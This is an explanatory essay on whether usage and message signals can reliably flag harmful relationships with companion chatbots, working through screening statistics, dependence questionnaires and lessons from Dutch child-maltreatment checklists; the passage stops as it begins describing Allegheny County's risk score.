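# Can behavioural signals reliably identify harmful relationships with chatbots?

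## What a flag has to find, and why rare harms are hard to screen for

A companion chatbot, such as Replika or Character.AI, is an AI system designed for sustained social and emotional conversation rather than for answering questions or finishing tasks. Today's companions run on large language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, so they can hold long, open-ended conversations and adapt to what a user told them earlier. Some users come to see theirs as a friend, a confidant or a romantic partner.

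People use general assistants in the same way. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites US surveys in which 4% of adults used chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice. Among teenagers, 12% used them for emotional support or advice and 16% for casual conversation. Such talk is a small share of what a general assistant handles, but the user base is so large that it still involves a great many people. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* cites an analysis by Chatterji and colleagues of about a million ChatGPT conversations, of which 1.9% touched on relationships and personal reflection.

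Companies, parents, schools and regulators want to identify users whose relationship with a chatbot has become harmful, but they mostly have to judge from outside. They rely on signals, which are anything observable in a person's usage, messages or offline conduct that might be evidence of a harmful relationship. A flag is a decision, made by software or a person, that someone's signals warrant a response. The response may be as light as an on-screen suggestion to take a break or as heavy as a phone call to the user's family.

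### Heavy use, attachment, overreliance and harm

A flag meant to detect harm can easily end up detecting something that only looks like it. Heavy use is the most common stand-in for harm because it is the easiest to count, but a student revising for exams and a lonely person talking through the evening can log the same hours. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* makes the point that, in this age group, similar amounts of use can go with casual enjoyment, occasional reassurance, or a central role in how someone manages their emotions.

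Attachment is a feeling, and people can be attached to a chatbot without suffering for it. Nguyen and colleagues recount that when the companion app Soulmate shut down, some of its users described losing a relationship and reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping. Their distress is good evidence that the attachment was real, but weaker evidence that it had been bad for them, since the closure caused the distress.

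Nguyen and colleagues define emotional overreliance as relying on a chatbot for emotional support in a way that becomes increasingly intense, compulsive, exclusive or damaging to the user's autonomy. A user might be unable to stop, let the chatbot make important judgements for them, or put it ahead of the people in their life. The definition deliberately sets no threshold in hours or messages. The researchers argue that setting one would require someone to decide how much emotional support from an AI is too much.

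Harm is an adverse outcome linked to the relationship, such as lost sleep, neglected schoolwork or lapsed friendships. The most severe cases brought the subject to public notice. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the mother of Sewell Setzer III, who was 14, alleges that he grew deeply attached to a Character.AI persona and withdrew from offline activities before he died by suicide. Much of what is known about the most severe cases comes from journalism. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, a review of that coverage, describes the reported crises as rare but severe.

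These conditions overlap, and all of them may be present in a case like the one alleged in *Garcia*, but none implies another. Even with overreliance and harm, the closest pair, researchers who read users' transcripts often find one without the other.

### The signals, and who can see them

| Kind of signal | Examples | Who can usually see it |
|---|---|---|
| Usage time | Hours a day, number of sessions, use late at night | The chatbot company; a parent with screen-time controls |
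| Message content | Statements that nobody else understands, or that the user prefers the chatbot to people | The chatbot company; a school monitoring service on school accounts or devices |
| Change over time | Use that climbs for months; a drift from homework questions to confiding | The chatbot company, within one account; family members, roughly |
| Offline conduct | Dropping friends, missing classes, sleeping badly | Parents, friends, teachers, clinicians |

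Platform-side signals are those the company can see, and third-party signals are those anyone else can see. Each party lacks context it needs to interpret its own signals. A company can count messages sent at three in the morning but does not know whether the sender still meets friends or has a second account with a competitor. A parent may notice that a teenager has stopped going out but not know that a chatbot is involved, because users often don't tell anyone. In a US survey, *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, 19.2% of the adolescents and young adults who responded had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, and 63.3% of those had told nobody.

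How often someone uses a chatbot may be a better signal of dependence than how long each session lasts. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly. The 74 who described themselves as dependent typically used them several times a day, compared with several times a week for the rest, and reported that their use had "increased a lot" rather than "a little". Session length did not distinguish the groups, although the researchers note that legislation on companion chatbots focuses on long sessions. They used a strict threshold for counting a difference as real, so they could have missed a modest effect of session length. Only five of the 74 used chatbots for anything like companionship, so the result casts doubt on long sessions as a signal of dependence in general but is weaker evidence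 about relationships.

### No diagnosis to check a flag against

Measuring how often a flag is right requires a reference standard, an independent judgement of who really has the condition. For many diseases, this is a biopsy or a specialist's examination. Harmful chatbot relationships have no such standard. In *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, a psychiatrist's review of the field, Vasiliu (2026) notes that neither of the two main diagnostic manuals, the American DSM-5-TR and the World Health Organization's ICD-11, includes a disorder of chatbot use. Both include gambling disorder, and ICD-11 also includes gaming disorder.

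Vasiliu offers four provisional features for clinicians to look for: failed attempts to cut down; damage to work, study or social life; use of the chatbot to regulate mood; and persistence despite knowing the consequences. These are sensible, but the review's definitions are less consistent. It ranks problematic use, dependence and addiction as rising levels of severity, each including the one below. But it defines problematic use by impairment or distress, and allows that a dependent person may have no clear impairment. Someone could therefore be dependent without meeting the definition of problematic use. Other researchers, whom Vasiliu cites, doubt that chatbot addiction exists and see a moral panic like those that greet most new technologies.

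Researchers use questionnaires in place of a diagnosis, and Vasiliu counts at least seven. Yankouskaya, Babiker and colleagues (2025) developed one of the more thoroughly studied, LLM-D12. They wrote 26 statements about relying on a language model, put them to 526 adults in the UK, and kept the twelve that formed the most consistent set. Respondents rate each one from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). One six-statement subscale measures Instrumental Dependency, which concerns tasks and decisions, with statements such as "Without it, I feel less confident when making decisions." The other measures Relationship Dependency, with statements such as "I interact with it as if it were a genuine companion."

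As measurement this is careful work. The team derived the two-part structure from a random half of the sample and confirmed it on the other half. Answers within each subscale rose and fell together closely, with a consistency coefficient of 0.91 for the relationship items and 0.84 for the instrumental ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The structure has also travelled. *Development and validation of the German version of the large language model* found it again among 402 German-speaking users, and so did *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* (2026). The Spanish study adds a useful detail about heavy use. People who used a model several times a day scored higher on instrumental dependency than those who used one less than daily, but the two groups did not differ on relationship dependency. (Treated as a continuous measure, frequency did go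 with both.)

So the questionnaire measures something stable, but its relationship items do little to show whether that something is bad for people. None of them concerns lost sleep, distress or neglected duties. One item is "It adds to my social life, making socializing more engaging and interesting," so a user whose social life has improved scores as more dependent. Yankouskaya and colleagues checked the scores against other questionnaires on trust in the model, attitudes to AI, internet addiction and enjoyment of hard thinking, but no clinician interviewed the participants. They acknowledge that dependency in their sense need not mean dysfunction, and that it is still unclear where companionship turns into dependency.

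The team discarded a statement about spending only as much time as intended, and took the loss of items like it as a sign that reliance on language models differs in kind from internet addiction. That inference deserves more doubt than they give it, because all seven statements that failed the first quality check were worded in reverse, so that agreement meant less dependence. Reversed wording often confuses respondents, so the statements may have failed because of their wording rather than their content. If so, the scale lost a question about self-control for a poor reason.

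Yu and colleagues, whose work Vasiliu summarises, based the 11 items of the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale on the proposed criteria for internet gaming disorder and tested them on 1,040 Taiwanese adults. The items cover preoccupation, loss of control, withdrawal, tolerance (needing more to get the same effect) and conflict with the rest of life, so they come nearer to harm than LLM-D12 does. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a randomised trial, used the scale to measure problematic use, and measured emotional dependence with a "craving" subscale originally written about other people. Vasiliu objects that scales of this kind risk circularity, because if the items come from a description of addiction, a high scorer will look addicted whether or not they are.

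Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use and found widespread borrowing of this sort, from scales for social media, smartphones, computers and, in one case, fast food. They also found single scores that combined things a screener would want to measure separately. One study's scale included both "I find it difficult to stop using ChatGPT", which is about lost control, and "ChatGPT is like an intimate friend", which is about attachment. A person can reach the same total by agreeing with either. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) avoided this problem by using separate sets of items for attachment, tolerance and withdrawal.

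Some scales have no cut-off, the score above which a person counts as a case. *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students* describes an eight-item scale whose scores researchers interpret only as higher or lower. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Initial Psychometric Evaluation of the Problematic Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Scale*, derived a cut-off from the answers of 19,484 Chinese schoolchildren who had used generative AI. A statistical procedure grouped the children by their answers to eight items and identified a high-scoring group of 7.2%. The researchers then found that a total score of 20.5 out of 32 best separated this group from the others. Because the group and the total both came from the same eight answers, they were almost guaranteed to agree. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against treating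 the figure as evidence of screening accuracy.

Scores on the scales do not match users' own accounts either. The 74 young adults who told Milton and colleagues that they were dependent still scored, on average, on the "disagree" side of every dependence scale in the survey, including items from the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale. They associated dependence more with turning to the chatbot for everything and feeling their skills fade. Either the scales miss a real problem or these users used the word loosely, and there is no way to tell which without a reference standard.

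The number of cases therefore remains very uncertain. According to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, one questionnaire found light to moderate dependence in 76% of 1,000 users. Wang and colleagues' high-scoring group was 7.2%. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that the messages of 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users indicate potentially heightened emotional attachment. The highest figure is about 500 times the lowest. The figures describe different populations and conditions, and whether screening looks feasible depends largely on which one is used.

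### The arithmetic of a rare condition

Four quantities govern how a screening test performs. The base rate, or prevalence, written p below, is the share of the screened population that really has the condition. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the test flags; computer scientists call it recall. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the test leaves alone. Positive predictive value, or PPV, is the share of flagged people who are real cases, which computer scientists call precision. Developers like to quote sensitivity and specificity. Anyone who has to act on a flag needs the PPV, and that depends on the base rate as well:

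PPV = (sens × p) / (sens × p + (1 − spec) × (1 − p))

The numerator is the share of the population that the test flags correctly. The denominator adds the share it flags by mistake. Suppose we screen 100,000 users with a test that has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, which would be respectable for a behavioural measure.

| Base rate | Real cases | Real cases flagged | Unaffected users flagged | PPV |
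|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 9,000 | 4,500 | 67% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| 0.15% | 150 | 135 | 4,993 | 2.6% |

The test is equally good in every row. The number of real cases falls by a factor of 67 across the rows, but the number of false alarms hardly changes because nearly everyone is unaffected at any of these base rates. At a base rate of 0.15%, the test produces 37 false alarms for each correct flag.

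Better sensitivity would barely help. Even at 100%, the last row would gain only 15 cases and the PPV would rise to 2.9%. Better specificity would help far more. For half the flags to be correct at a base rate of 0.15%, the test could wrongly flag no more than 135 of the 99,850 unaffected people, matching the 135 it flags correctly. That is a false-positive rate of about 0.135%, or a specificity of about 99.87%. OpenAI acknowledges the general point in a footnote to its estimates, which says that for a disease affecting one person in 10,000, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

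It is also hard to prove that a test is this specific. By a standard rule of thumb, an evaluator would have to test about 2,200 unaffected people without a single false alarm to be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below 0.135%. The reference standard would also have to be more accurate than the test. If the experts who label the cases are wrong about one person in a hundred, an evaluator can't use their labels to confirm a false-alarm rate of about one in 740.

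McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, built a classifier (software that labels text) to find mental health conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot transcripts. To test it, two of the researchers read 370 randomly chosen conversations and marked each as related to mental health or not, and a third settled their disagreements. The classifier flagged 87% of the conversations the researchers had marked as related to mental health (its sensitivity) and correctly left out 95% of the others (its specificity). Of all the conversations it flagged, 67% were ones the researchers had marked as related to mental health (its PPV).

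That is close to the first row of the table because real cases were also common in this sample. The three figures are consistent only if about one conversation in ten was a real case, or about 38 in total. The classifier caught about 33 of them and raised about 16 false alarms. With the same sensitivity and specificity at a base rate of 0.15%, its PPV would be about 2.5%.

The researchers then ran the classifier over 620,699 ChatGPT conversations. It marked 4.90% of them under a wide definition, which included any conversation with at least some mental health content, and 0.21% under a narrow one, which required a real person explicitly seeking help with a psychological problem. McBain and colleagues stress this 23-fold gap. But a classifier with 95% specificity would mark about 5% of a collection that contained no mental health conversations at all. Either its specificity was higher over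 the full collection than in the sample of 370, or the validation used a different cut-off, or many of the 30,394 conversations marked under the wide definition were false alarms. The specificity estimate rests on only about 16 errors, which is too few to tell which explanation is right.

The human labels were not very reliable either. The two readers agreed on 94% of conversations, but most were plainly about something else and easy to agree on. Kappa, a statistic that discounts agreement expected by chance, was 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement. The readers disagreed on 22 conversations in a sample with perhaps 38 real cases, even though they only had to recognise a topic, which is an easy task. They would surely disagree more if they had to judge from the same text whether a relationship was harming someone.

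### What repetition does

A medical screening programme might test a person every few years, but a chatbot company can test every user every week, or after every message, and each test is another chance of a false flag. Suppose a test wrongly flags only 0.1% of unaffected users in any one week, far fewer than the test in the table. The chance that an unaffected user goes 52 weeks without a flag is 0.999 to the power of 52, or about 95%, so roughly 5% of unaffected users get at least one false flag in a year. Among ten million unaffected users, that is half a million people. If the test had the table's 5% error rate and were repeated weekly, 93% of unaffected users would get at least one false flag in a year.

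The calculation assumes that each week's errors are independent, but they won't be. Someone who writes effusively, or who is drafting a novel about a doomed romance, will set off the same classifier repeatedly. When errors cluster like this, fewer unaffected people receive a flag over the year, but those people receive many. In the example, the true share of unaffected people flagged over the year lies between 0.1% and 5%.

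Repeated screening can also reduce false flags, if a flag requires more than one bad week. If errors are independent, requiring two flagged weeks within the year would cut the share of unaffected users caught from 5% to about 0.13%, though the novelist would still be caught. Nguyen and colleagues similarly recommend, on behavioural grounds, that companies respond to recurring and compounding patterns and not to isolated signals. Waiting for a second flagged week delays the response, which matters little for a slow drift into isolation but a great deal for someone in acute danger.

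### When a weak flag is still worth acting on

A low PPV does not by itself make a flag useless, and this is the main reply to everything above. What matters is the balance of consequences. Let B be the benefit to a real case of whatever response follows the flag, and C the cost of the same response to someone who is fine. Acting on flags does more good than harm, on average, when

PPV × B > (1 − PPV) × C

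or, put differently, when B is larger than C by more than the ratio of false flags to correct ones. For the test in the bottom row of the table, that ratio is 37.

An on-screen reminder to take a break briefly irritates an unaffected user. If it does a real case even a little good, that benefit could easily outweigh the irritation caused by 37 mistaken reminders. A call to the family can do more harm. It may expose private conversations, start a quarrel, or teach a young person never to confide in anything again. With 37 mistaken calls for every correct one, the correct one would have to do an enormous amount of good to justify them. It might do so if a life is in immediate danger, but it is hard to see how it could for a user who has merely grown too fond of a chatbot.

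The reply is sound, but it is easy to rely on it too much. B is the benefit of the response, not the seriousness of the problem. If a break reminder changes nothing, B is zero and no PPV is high enough to justify sending it. McBain and colleagues acknowledge that they did not evaluate whether this kind of monitoring would improve anyone's health. B can also be negative, as when a call reaches a parent who is the reason the child turned to a chatbot. C is easy to underestimate too. In the survey of young Americans, 91.7% of those who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice found it somewhat or very helpful, so a response that scares off unaffected users takes away something they value. Even a response that is a small burden once becomes a larger one when it arrives every week.

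Two-stage screening is the usual approach when a test is weak and the response to a positive result has serious consequences. Everyone gets a cheap, sensitive test, and only those it flags get a slower, more specific one. In the 0.15% example, the first stage leaves 135 real cases among 5,128 flagged users. If a trained reviewer then examined all of them, again with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, about 122 real cases and 250 unaffected people would remain, raising the PPV from 2.6% to 33%. If the reviewer's specificity were 99%, the PPV would be 71%. A company might send the reminder to everyone flagged at the first stage, but contact other people only about users who are still flagged after the second.

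Adding a second stage means that somebody has to carry out 5,128 reviews to find 122 people, and read the private messages of about 5,000 users who are fine. Overall sensitivity drops to 81%, because both stages must flag a case. The gain in PPV also depends on the two stages making different mistakes. If a reviewer reads the same effusive messages as the classifier, the same phrases may well mislead both. The second stage helps most when it brings in new information, such as a conversation with the user or knowledge of their life offline, but a chatbot company seldom has either.

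Reviewers who see only flagged users also never see the 15 cases that the first test missed. Unless someone looks for those cases, the programme will seem to miss fewer people than it does. Statisticians call this verification bias, and it has been a problem in hospital screening for child maltreatment for years.

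## Checklists for child maltreatment in emergency departments

Child maltreatment includes neglect as well as physical, sexual and emotional abuse. It mostly happens inside families that outsiders see only briefly, and the child may be too young or too frightened to describe it. Doctors and nurses have to infer it from indirect signs, such as an injury that doesn't fit the parents' account, and each sign also occurs in families where nothing is wrong. Anyone trying to detect harmful chatbot relationships from outside has a similar problem, and paediatric researchers have been testing ways to deal with it for more than forty years.

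There are good reasons to want a screening test. In *Is early detection of abused children possible?* (2013), Bailhache, Leroy and colleagues cite a French study of 53 infants who died suspicious or violent deaths. Post-mortem examinations found signs of earlier abuse, such as fractures of different ages, in 25 of them, but only eight were already known to be victims.

### SPUTOVAMO and Escape

The Netherlands has taken screening further than most countries. Dutch hospitals began using a checklist called SPUTOVAMO in 1996, and from January 2009 the national health inspectorate required emergency departments to screen every child. Out-of-hours GP centres have had to screen since 2011. SPUTOVAMO is the usual way to comply, although *The Value of a Checklist for Child Abuse in Out-of-Hours Primary Care* (Schouten, van Stel and colleagues, 2017) describes it as one of the recommended tools, not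 a compulsory one.

Most versions of the checklist have five or six yes-or-no questions. One asks whether the injury is "compatible with history and corresponding with age of child", and another whether parent and child behave appropriately towards each other. A nurse or doctor fills in the form during the visit. A single abnormal answer flags the child, and a doctor then looks more closely.

Escape is a similar checklist with six questions. Five ask about specific signs, for example "Was seeking medical help unnecessarily delayed?" The other asks whether anything else makes the nurse doubt the safety of the child or the family. *Accuracy of a screening instrument to identify potential child abuse* (Louwers, Korfage and colleagues, 2013) reports a test of the checklist in three Dutch hospitals, and Louwers gives a fuller account in a doctoral thesis from the same year.

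The open question identified more potential victims than any of the specific ones. Nurses answering it recorded a concern for 30 of the 55 children whom experts later judged to be potential victims. They recorded a delay in seeking help, which sounds like harder evidence, for only six of the 55, but also for 135 other children. This is not quite a fair test of professional judgement against listed signs, because the experts considered only children about whom staff were already worried, which was bound to favour a question about staff worry.

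### Why sensitivity ranges from 15% to 100%

*Identifying children exposed to maltreatment* (McTavish, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 31 studies of tools for identifying maltreated children, including both of these checklists. None of the studies measured whether using a tool left children better off. The reviewers rated the risk of bias as unclear in one study and high in the rest. They found no randomised trials, although other researchers have run such trials of screening adults for partner violence.

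The review by Bailhache and colleagues, since updated, covered 13 studies and found sensitivities from 26% to 97%. Every tool with a sensitivity above 90% had a specificity below 90%. In 11 of the 13 studies, the tool could identify only children who already had clinical symptoms. Bailhache and colleagues counted this as a separate failure, because screening is meant to find children before they are seriously harmed.

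The results for SPUTOVAMO and Escape vary just as much, even though the two forms contain nearly the same questions. Schouten and colleagues studied children at out-of-hours GP centres around Utrecht. *Value of systematic detection of physical child abuse at emergency rooms* (Sittig, Uiterwaal and colleagues, 2016) covers injured children under eight at four emergency departments. *Screening for child abuse by using a checklist and physical examinations* reports on a hospital in Amsterdam. McTavish and colleagues also summarise an Iranian study of Escape by Dinpanah and colleagues.

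| Study | Checklist | What counted as a case | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schouten and colleagues | SPUTOVAMO | A report to child protection within ten months | 15% | 98% |
| *Screening for child abuse by using a checklist and physical examinations* | SPUTOVAMO | Diagnosis by an expert panel or the child abuse agency | 78% | 36% |
| Louwers and colleagues | Escape | Potential abuse, in the view of an expert panel | 80% | 98% |
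| Sittig and colleagues | SPUTOVAMO | Physical abuse, in the view of an expert panel | 100% | 86% |
| Dinpanah and colleagues | Escape | Confirmed maltreatment among suspected children | 100% | 98% |

The results differ partly because the teams looked for different things. Sittig and colleagues wanted to know whether someone had inflicted the injury the doctor was examining. Schouten and colleagues counted any report to child protection over the following ten months, and these reports most often concerned emotional neglect. They point out that emotional neglect is a repeated pattern, which a GP who sees a child once has almost no chance of recognising. Some of the reports may also have concerned events after the visit.

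Small numbers explain more of it. The 100% in Sittig and colleagues' study is three children out of three, with a 95% confidence interval of 29% to 100%. But the biggest distortions come from how the researchers handled children the checklist had not flagged.

### The children nobody checked

Suppose 10,000 children visit a hospital and 100 of them are abused. A checklist flags 200 children, 40 of them abused, so its true sensitivity is 40%. The evaluators don't know that, and their estimate depends on which children they investigate.

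| Whom the evaluators investigate | Abused children found among the flagged | Abused children found among the unflagged | Apparent sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| Flagged children only | 40 | 0 | 100% |
| Flagged children, and unflagged ones who happen to worry a doctor | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| Flagged children, and a random 15% of the rest | 40 | 9 | 82% |
| The same, with the 9 scaled up to all unflagged children | 40 | 60 | 40% |

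The second and third rows show verification bias, because the evaluators count children they never investigated as not maltreated. Investigating a random sample of unflagged children solves the problem, but only if the evaluators weight each sampled child to represent several others.

The Iranian study resembles the second row. The researchers obtained a reference standard for only about 137 children with suspected maltreatment, out of 6,120. They were very unlikely to find a case the checklist had missed, so the sensitivity of 100% is very weak evidence that it misses few cases.

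The Dutch Escape study resembles the third. Nurses completed the form for 18,275 children, just under half of those who visited, and flagged 420. Doctors referred 89 children to their hospital's child abuse team, whether or not the checklist had flagged them. An expert panel read the notes on those 89 and judged 55 to be potential cases. The checklist had flagged 44 of the 55, which gives the sensitivity of 80%. McTavish and colleagues write that only 55 of the 18,275 children received the reference standard, but Louwers reports that the panel reviewed 89 and that 55 was the number of potential cases it found. Either way, more than 99% of the children did not receive the reference standard. A child the checklist missed could affect the sensitivity figure only if a doctor had referred that child anyway.

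Louwers also followed up children at one of the three hospitals by matching its records with those of the local child abuse agency. The agency received reports about 26 of the screened children within three months of their visit and later judged those reports justified. The checklist had flagged eight of these children, a sensitivity of 31%. Louwers argues that this figure is too harsh, because some of the 26 had come in with a fever or a sore throat and may have shown no signs of maltreatment. Leaving out the least suspicious visits raises the sensitivity to 39%, which is still half the original estimate.

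Sittig and colleagues designed their study to avoid verification bias. The checklist flagged 112 of 4,290 children. Three paediatricians with forensic experience then assessed the flagged children and a random 15% of the others, without knowing which had been flagged. They had hospital notes and six months of follow-up for each child, and for most they also had an interview with the parents and information from the family's doctor. They found three physically abused children, all of whom the checklist had flagged.

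This is the best evidence available on either checklist, but it rests on only three cases. If 18 of the unflagged children had been abused, the random sample would still have had about a one-in-twenty chance of including none of them, and the true sensitivity would have been 14%. Over the next few years, the child protection agency received reports of physical abuse for 7% of the flagged children and 1.5% of the unflagged, so a flag did indicate higher risk. But 63 of the 70 reports concerned unflagged children, because that group was much larger. This gives some reason for caution about the checklist's sensitivity, although many of those reports may have concerned later events.

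The last two rows of the table matter because researchers do forget to scale up counts from a sample. Sittig and colleagues attributed six children's injuries to neglect. The checklist had flagged five of the six, so they reported a sensitivity of 83%. But the unflagged child came from a 15% sample of unflagged children and therefore represents about seven, which lowers the sensitivity to about 43%. The researchers made this adjustment when they estimated how common neglect was, but not when they calculated sensitivity.

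Schouten and colleagues gave two figures for the share of reported children whom the checklist had flagged. Nine of the 108 flagged children were reported to child protection, as were 52 of the 5,484 unflagged children in their sample. The checklist had therefore flagged nine of the 61 reported children, which is the 15% in the table of studies. Scaled up to all 50,671 children who visited, the 52 become an estimated 478, and the share falls to nine of 487, or 1.8%.

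*A validated Screening instrument for Child Abuse and Neglect (SCAN)*, a later study by Hoedeman, Puiman and colleagues (2022), shows the size of the bias within a single dataset. The researchers pooled the records of 24,963 children from three of the Dutch studies and looked for the questions that best separated maltreated children from the rest. They measured the separation with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen maltreated child gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen other child. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

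Expert teams had never assessed 23,402 of the unflagged children. When Hoedeman and colleagues counted all of these as not maltreated, a three-question version had an AUC of 0.79. They then searched the child abuse agencies' records for reports about unflagged children in the months after the visit. The number of cases rose from 102 to 209, and the AUC for the same questions and the same children fell to 0.64. The team then recommended the instrument, adding the open question about safety by consensus.

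Specificity can also be distorted when experts don't assess every child. The Amsterdam study's specificity of 36% is based on the 193 children whom experts assessed, out of 7,988 with a completed checklist. The experts saw few children who had no problems and tested negative, so the calculation included few correct negative results. Only 4.3% of the children in the study tested positive, so the checklist can't have wrongly flagged 64% of those without problems.

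Incorporation bias is a separate problem, in which a test's result affects who is counted as a case. The experts in the Escape study could see the checklist's conclusion in the notes they were judging. If a flag made them more suspicious, the checklist was partly being compared against its own result. Sittig and colleagues avoided this by deleting the checklist's result from the files.

*Insufficient evidence for the use of a physical examination to detect maltreatment* (Hoytema van Konijnenburg, Teeuw and colleagues, 2013) describes an extreme example, a study of Egyptian schoolchildren. The researchers in that study counted a child as abused only if the child reported abuse and a physical examination also found signs of it. A child who reported abuse but had no physical signs counted as not abused, so the examination could never miss a case.

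### False alarms per 100,000 children

To show how screening might affect a population, McTavish and colleagues applied Sittig and colleagues' estimates of sensitivity and specificity to 100,000 injured children, assuming that 2% were maltreated.

| | Physical abuse | Neglect |
|---|---|---|
| Maltreated children | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Correctly flagged | 2,000 | 1,666 |
| Missed | 0 | 334 |
| Wrongly flagged | 13,230 | 13,034 |
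| PPV | 13% | 11% |

On these figures, about seven of every eight flags for physical abuse would be wrong. The reviewers warn that every wrongly flagged child could face a stressful investigation, and they conclude that the harms of screening may outweigh its benefits.

However, the model wrongly implies that the checklist flags 15% of injured children, when in the study it flagged 2.6%. The specificity of 86% comes from comparing all the flagged children with a 15% sample of the unflagged, without scaling the sample up. Counting all 4,153 unflagged children raises specificity to about 97.7% and cuts false alarms by a factor of six.

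The assumed base rate is also much higher than the rate Sittig and colleagues found. The model uses 2%, a figure from earlier studies of maltreatment in emergency departments, while their panel judged that 0.07% of the children had been physically abused. Sittig and colleagues suspect that most of the earlier studies overestimated the rate. Their own figure may be too low for other purposes, because they excluded obvious victims and defined abuse narrowly. The next table shows how each change affects the estimate for physical abuse, still assuming that the checklist misses nobody.

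| Per 100,000 injured children | Abused and flagged | Wrongly flagged | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model as published | 2,000 | 13,230 | 13% |
| Specificity corrected, base rate 2% | 2,000 | about 2,240 | 47% |
| Specificity corrected, base rate 0.07% | about 70 | about 2,280 | 3% |

In the study, three of the 100 flagged children whom the panel assessed had been abused, which matches the bottom row. The published 13% is closer to this 3% than the 47% is, but only because it was calculated with a specificity that was too low, which partly offset a base rate that was probably too high.

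For neglect, the correction also lowers the checklist's sensitivity to 43%, which means it would miss about 1,150 of 2,000 neglected children rather than 334. Even the corrected estimate depends on a single missed child and on a judgement the experts could not make consistently. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the three paediatricians scored 0.82 on whether someone had inflicted an injury, but 0.07 on whether neglect had caused it.

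Changing the threshold for a flag reduces one kind of error but increases the other. *Diagnostic Tools in the Detection of Physical Child Abuse* describes a US index that gives injured children a score. A cut-off of 3 gives a sensitivity of 86.6% and a specificity of 80.5%, while a cut-off of 4 gives 71.8% and 93.1%. At the 2% base rate, the higher cut-off would reduce false alarms per 100,000 children from about 19,100 to 6,800 but miss about 300 more abused children.

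### Screening everyone or staying alert

McTavish and colleagues favour case-finding over screening, in which staff ask every child the same questions. In case-finding, a professional who knows the signs of maltreatment watches for them during ordinary care and follows up in a way that suits the child. The World Health Organization recommends this approach and has stated that there is "no evidence to support universal screening or routine inquiry". NICE, which issues clinical guidance in England, distinguishes between considering maltreatment as one possible explanation and suspecting it, so a doctor can look further into a puzzling injury without yet accusing anyone.

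Case-finding makes better use of context, but its accuracy is largely unknown. McTavish and colleagues found no study that compared the two approaches by what happened to the children. Doctors left to their own judgement miss 11% to 64% of cases, according to the estimates that Sittig and colleagues cite. The argument for case-finding therefore rests mainly on the weakness of the checklists.

Supporters of checklists reply that a flag only prompts a doctor to look again. McTavish and colleagues assume in their model that child protection investigates every flag, but they acknowledge that this may not happen outside a study. It didn't happen at the hospital where Louwers followed children up, where the checklist flagged 321 children. After examining them, doctors referred 25 to the hospital's own child abuse team and reported eight to the outside agency, which judged seven of the reports justified.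 For most of the other families, a false alarm probably meant some extra attention from a doctor. This is a favourable form of two-stage screening, because the doctor adds new information by taking a full history and examining the child.

A checklist may also make busy staff think of abuse when they otherwise wouldn't. Across seven hospitals and 104,028 visits, Louwers found that staff suspected abuse in 0.5% of screened children and 0.1% of unscreened children. The difference may not be due to screening, because staff didn't choose at random whom to screen. At the university hospital, where awareness of abuse was already high, screening made no difference. The figures also count suspicions, which a checklist could increase without identifying more victims. A randomised trial would give better evidence, but Louwers writes that Dutch law does not allow one.

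Schouten and colleagues found the lowest detection rate, but they still see a use for the form. They recommend a two-question version to raise awareness, and say explicitly that it is not a diagnostic test. They think it gives doctors more than a gut feeling to go on when they start a conversation about safety. They add that no family or GP reported any harm from the screening, but families had little reason to report harm to the people running it.

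Flags may also help identify families that need support. Sittig and colleagues' panel judged that 33 of the 100 flagged children came from families that needed some help from social services, compared with about 12% of all the children in the study. A doctor who responded to a flag by offering help would be right much more often than one who alleged abuse. This finding is also uncertain, because the panel's agreement on who needed help was only fair, at 0.40.

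Later work has not settled the dispute. *Screening tools used by paediatric healthcare providers to identify child maltreatment*, a 2025 review, is more favourable to such tools than McTavish and colleagues are. But eight of the studies it covers reported no sensitivity or specificity, and no tool covered every kind of maltreatment. In *Screening Adult Patients in Emergency Departments (EDs) for Risk Factors*, Dovik, Cattell and colleagues (2026) describe a Swedish pilot of a different approach, which screens adult patients for conditions that put children at home at risk.

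Official bodies also doubt how much acting early helps. The US Preventive Services Task Force's *Prevention of Child Maltreatment* (2024) found too little evidence to weigh the benefits and harms of primary care interventions to prevent maltreatment in children with no signs of it. *Primary care interventions to prevent child maltreatment*, the evidence review behind that statement, found either no benefit or too little evidence to tell, and warned of possible bias in how professionals identify and report families. Neither document evaluates the Dutch checklists, but both suggest that even a correct early warning may not lead to an effective intervention.

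### Allegheny County's risk score

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced in 2016, computes a score from records the county already holds, whereas a checklist depends on what a nurse notices. When someone phones the child protection hotline about a family, the software uses data such as earlier child welfare cases and jail records to produce a score from 1 to 20. The score estimates how likely the authorities are to remove the child from home within two years. A human call screener sees it and decides whether to investigate.

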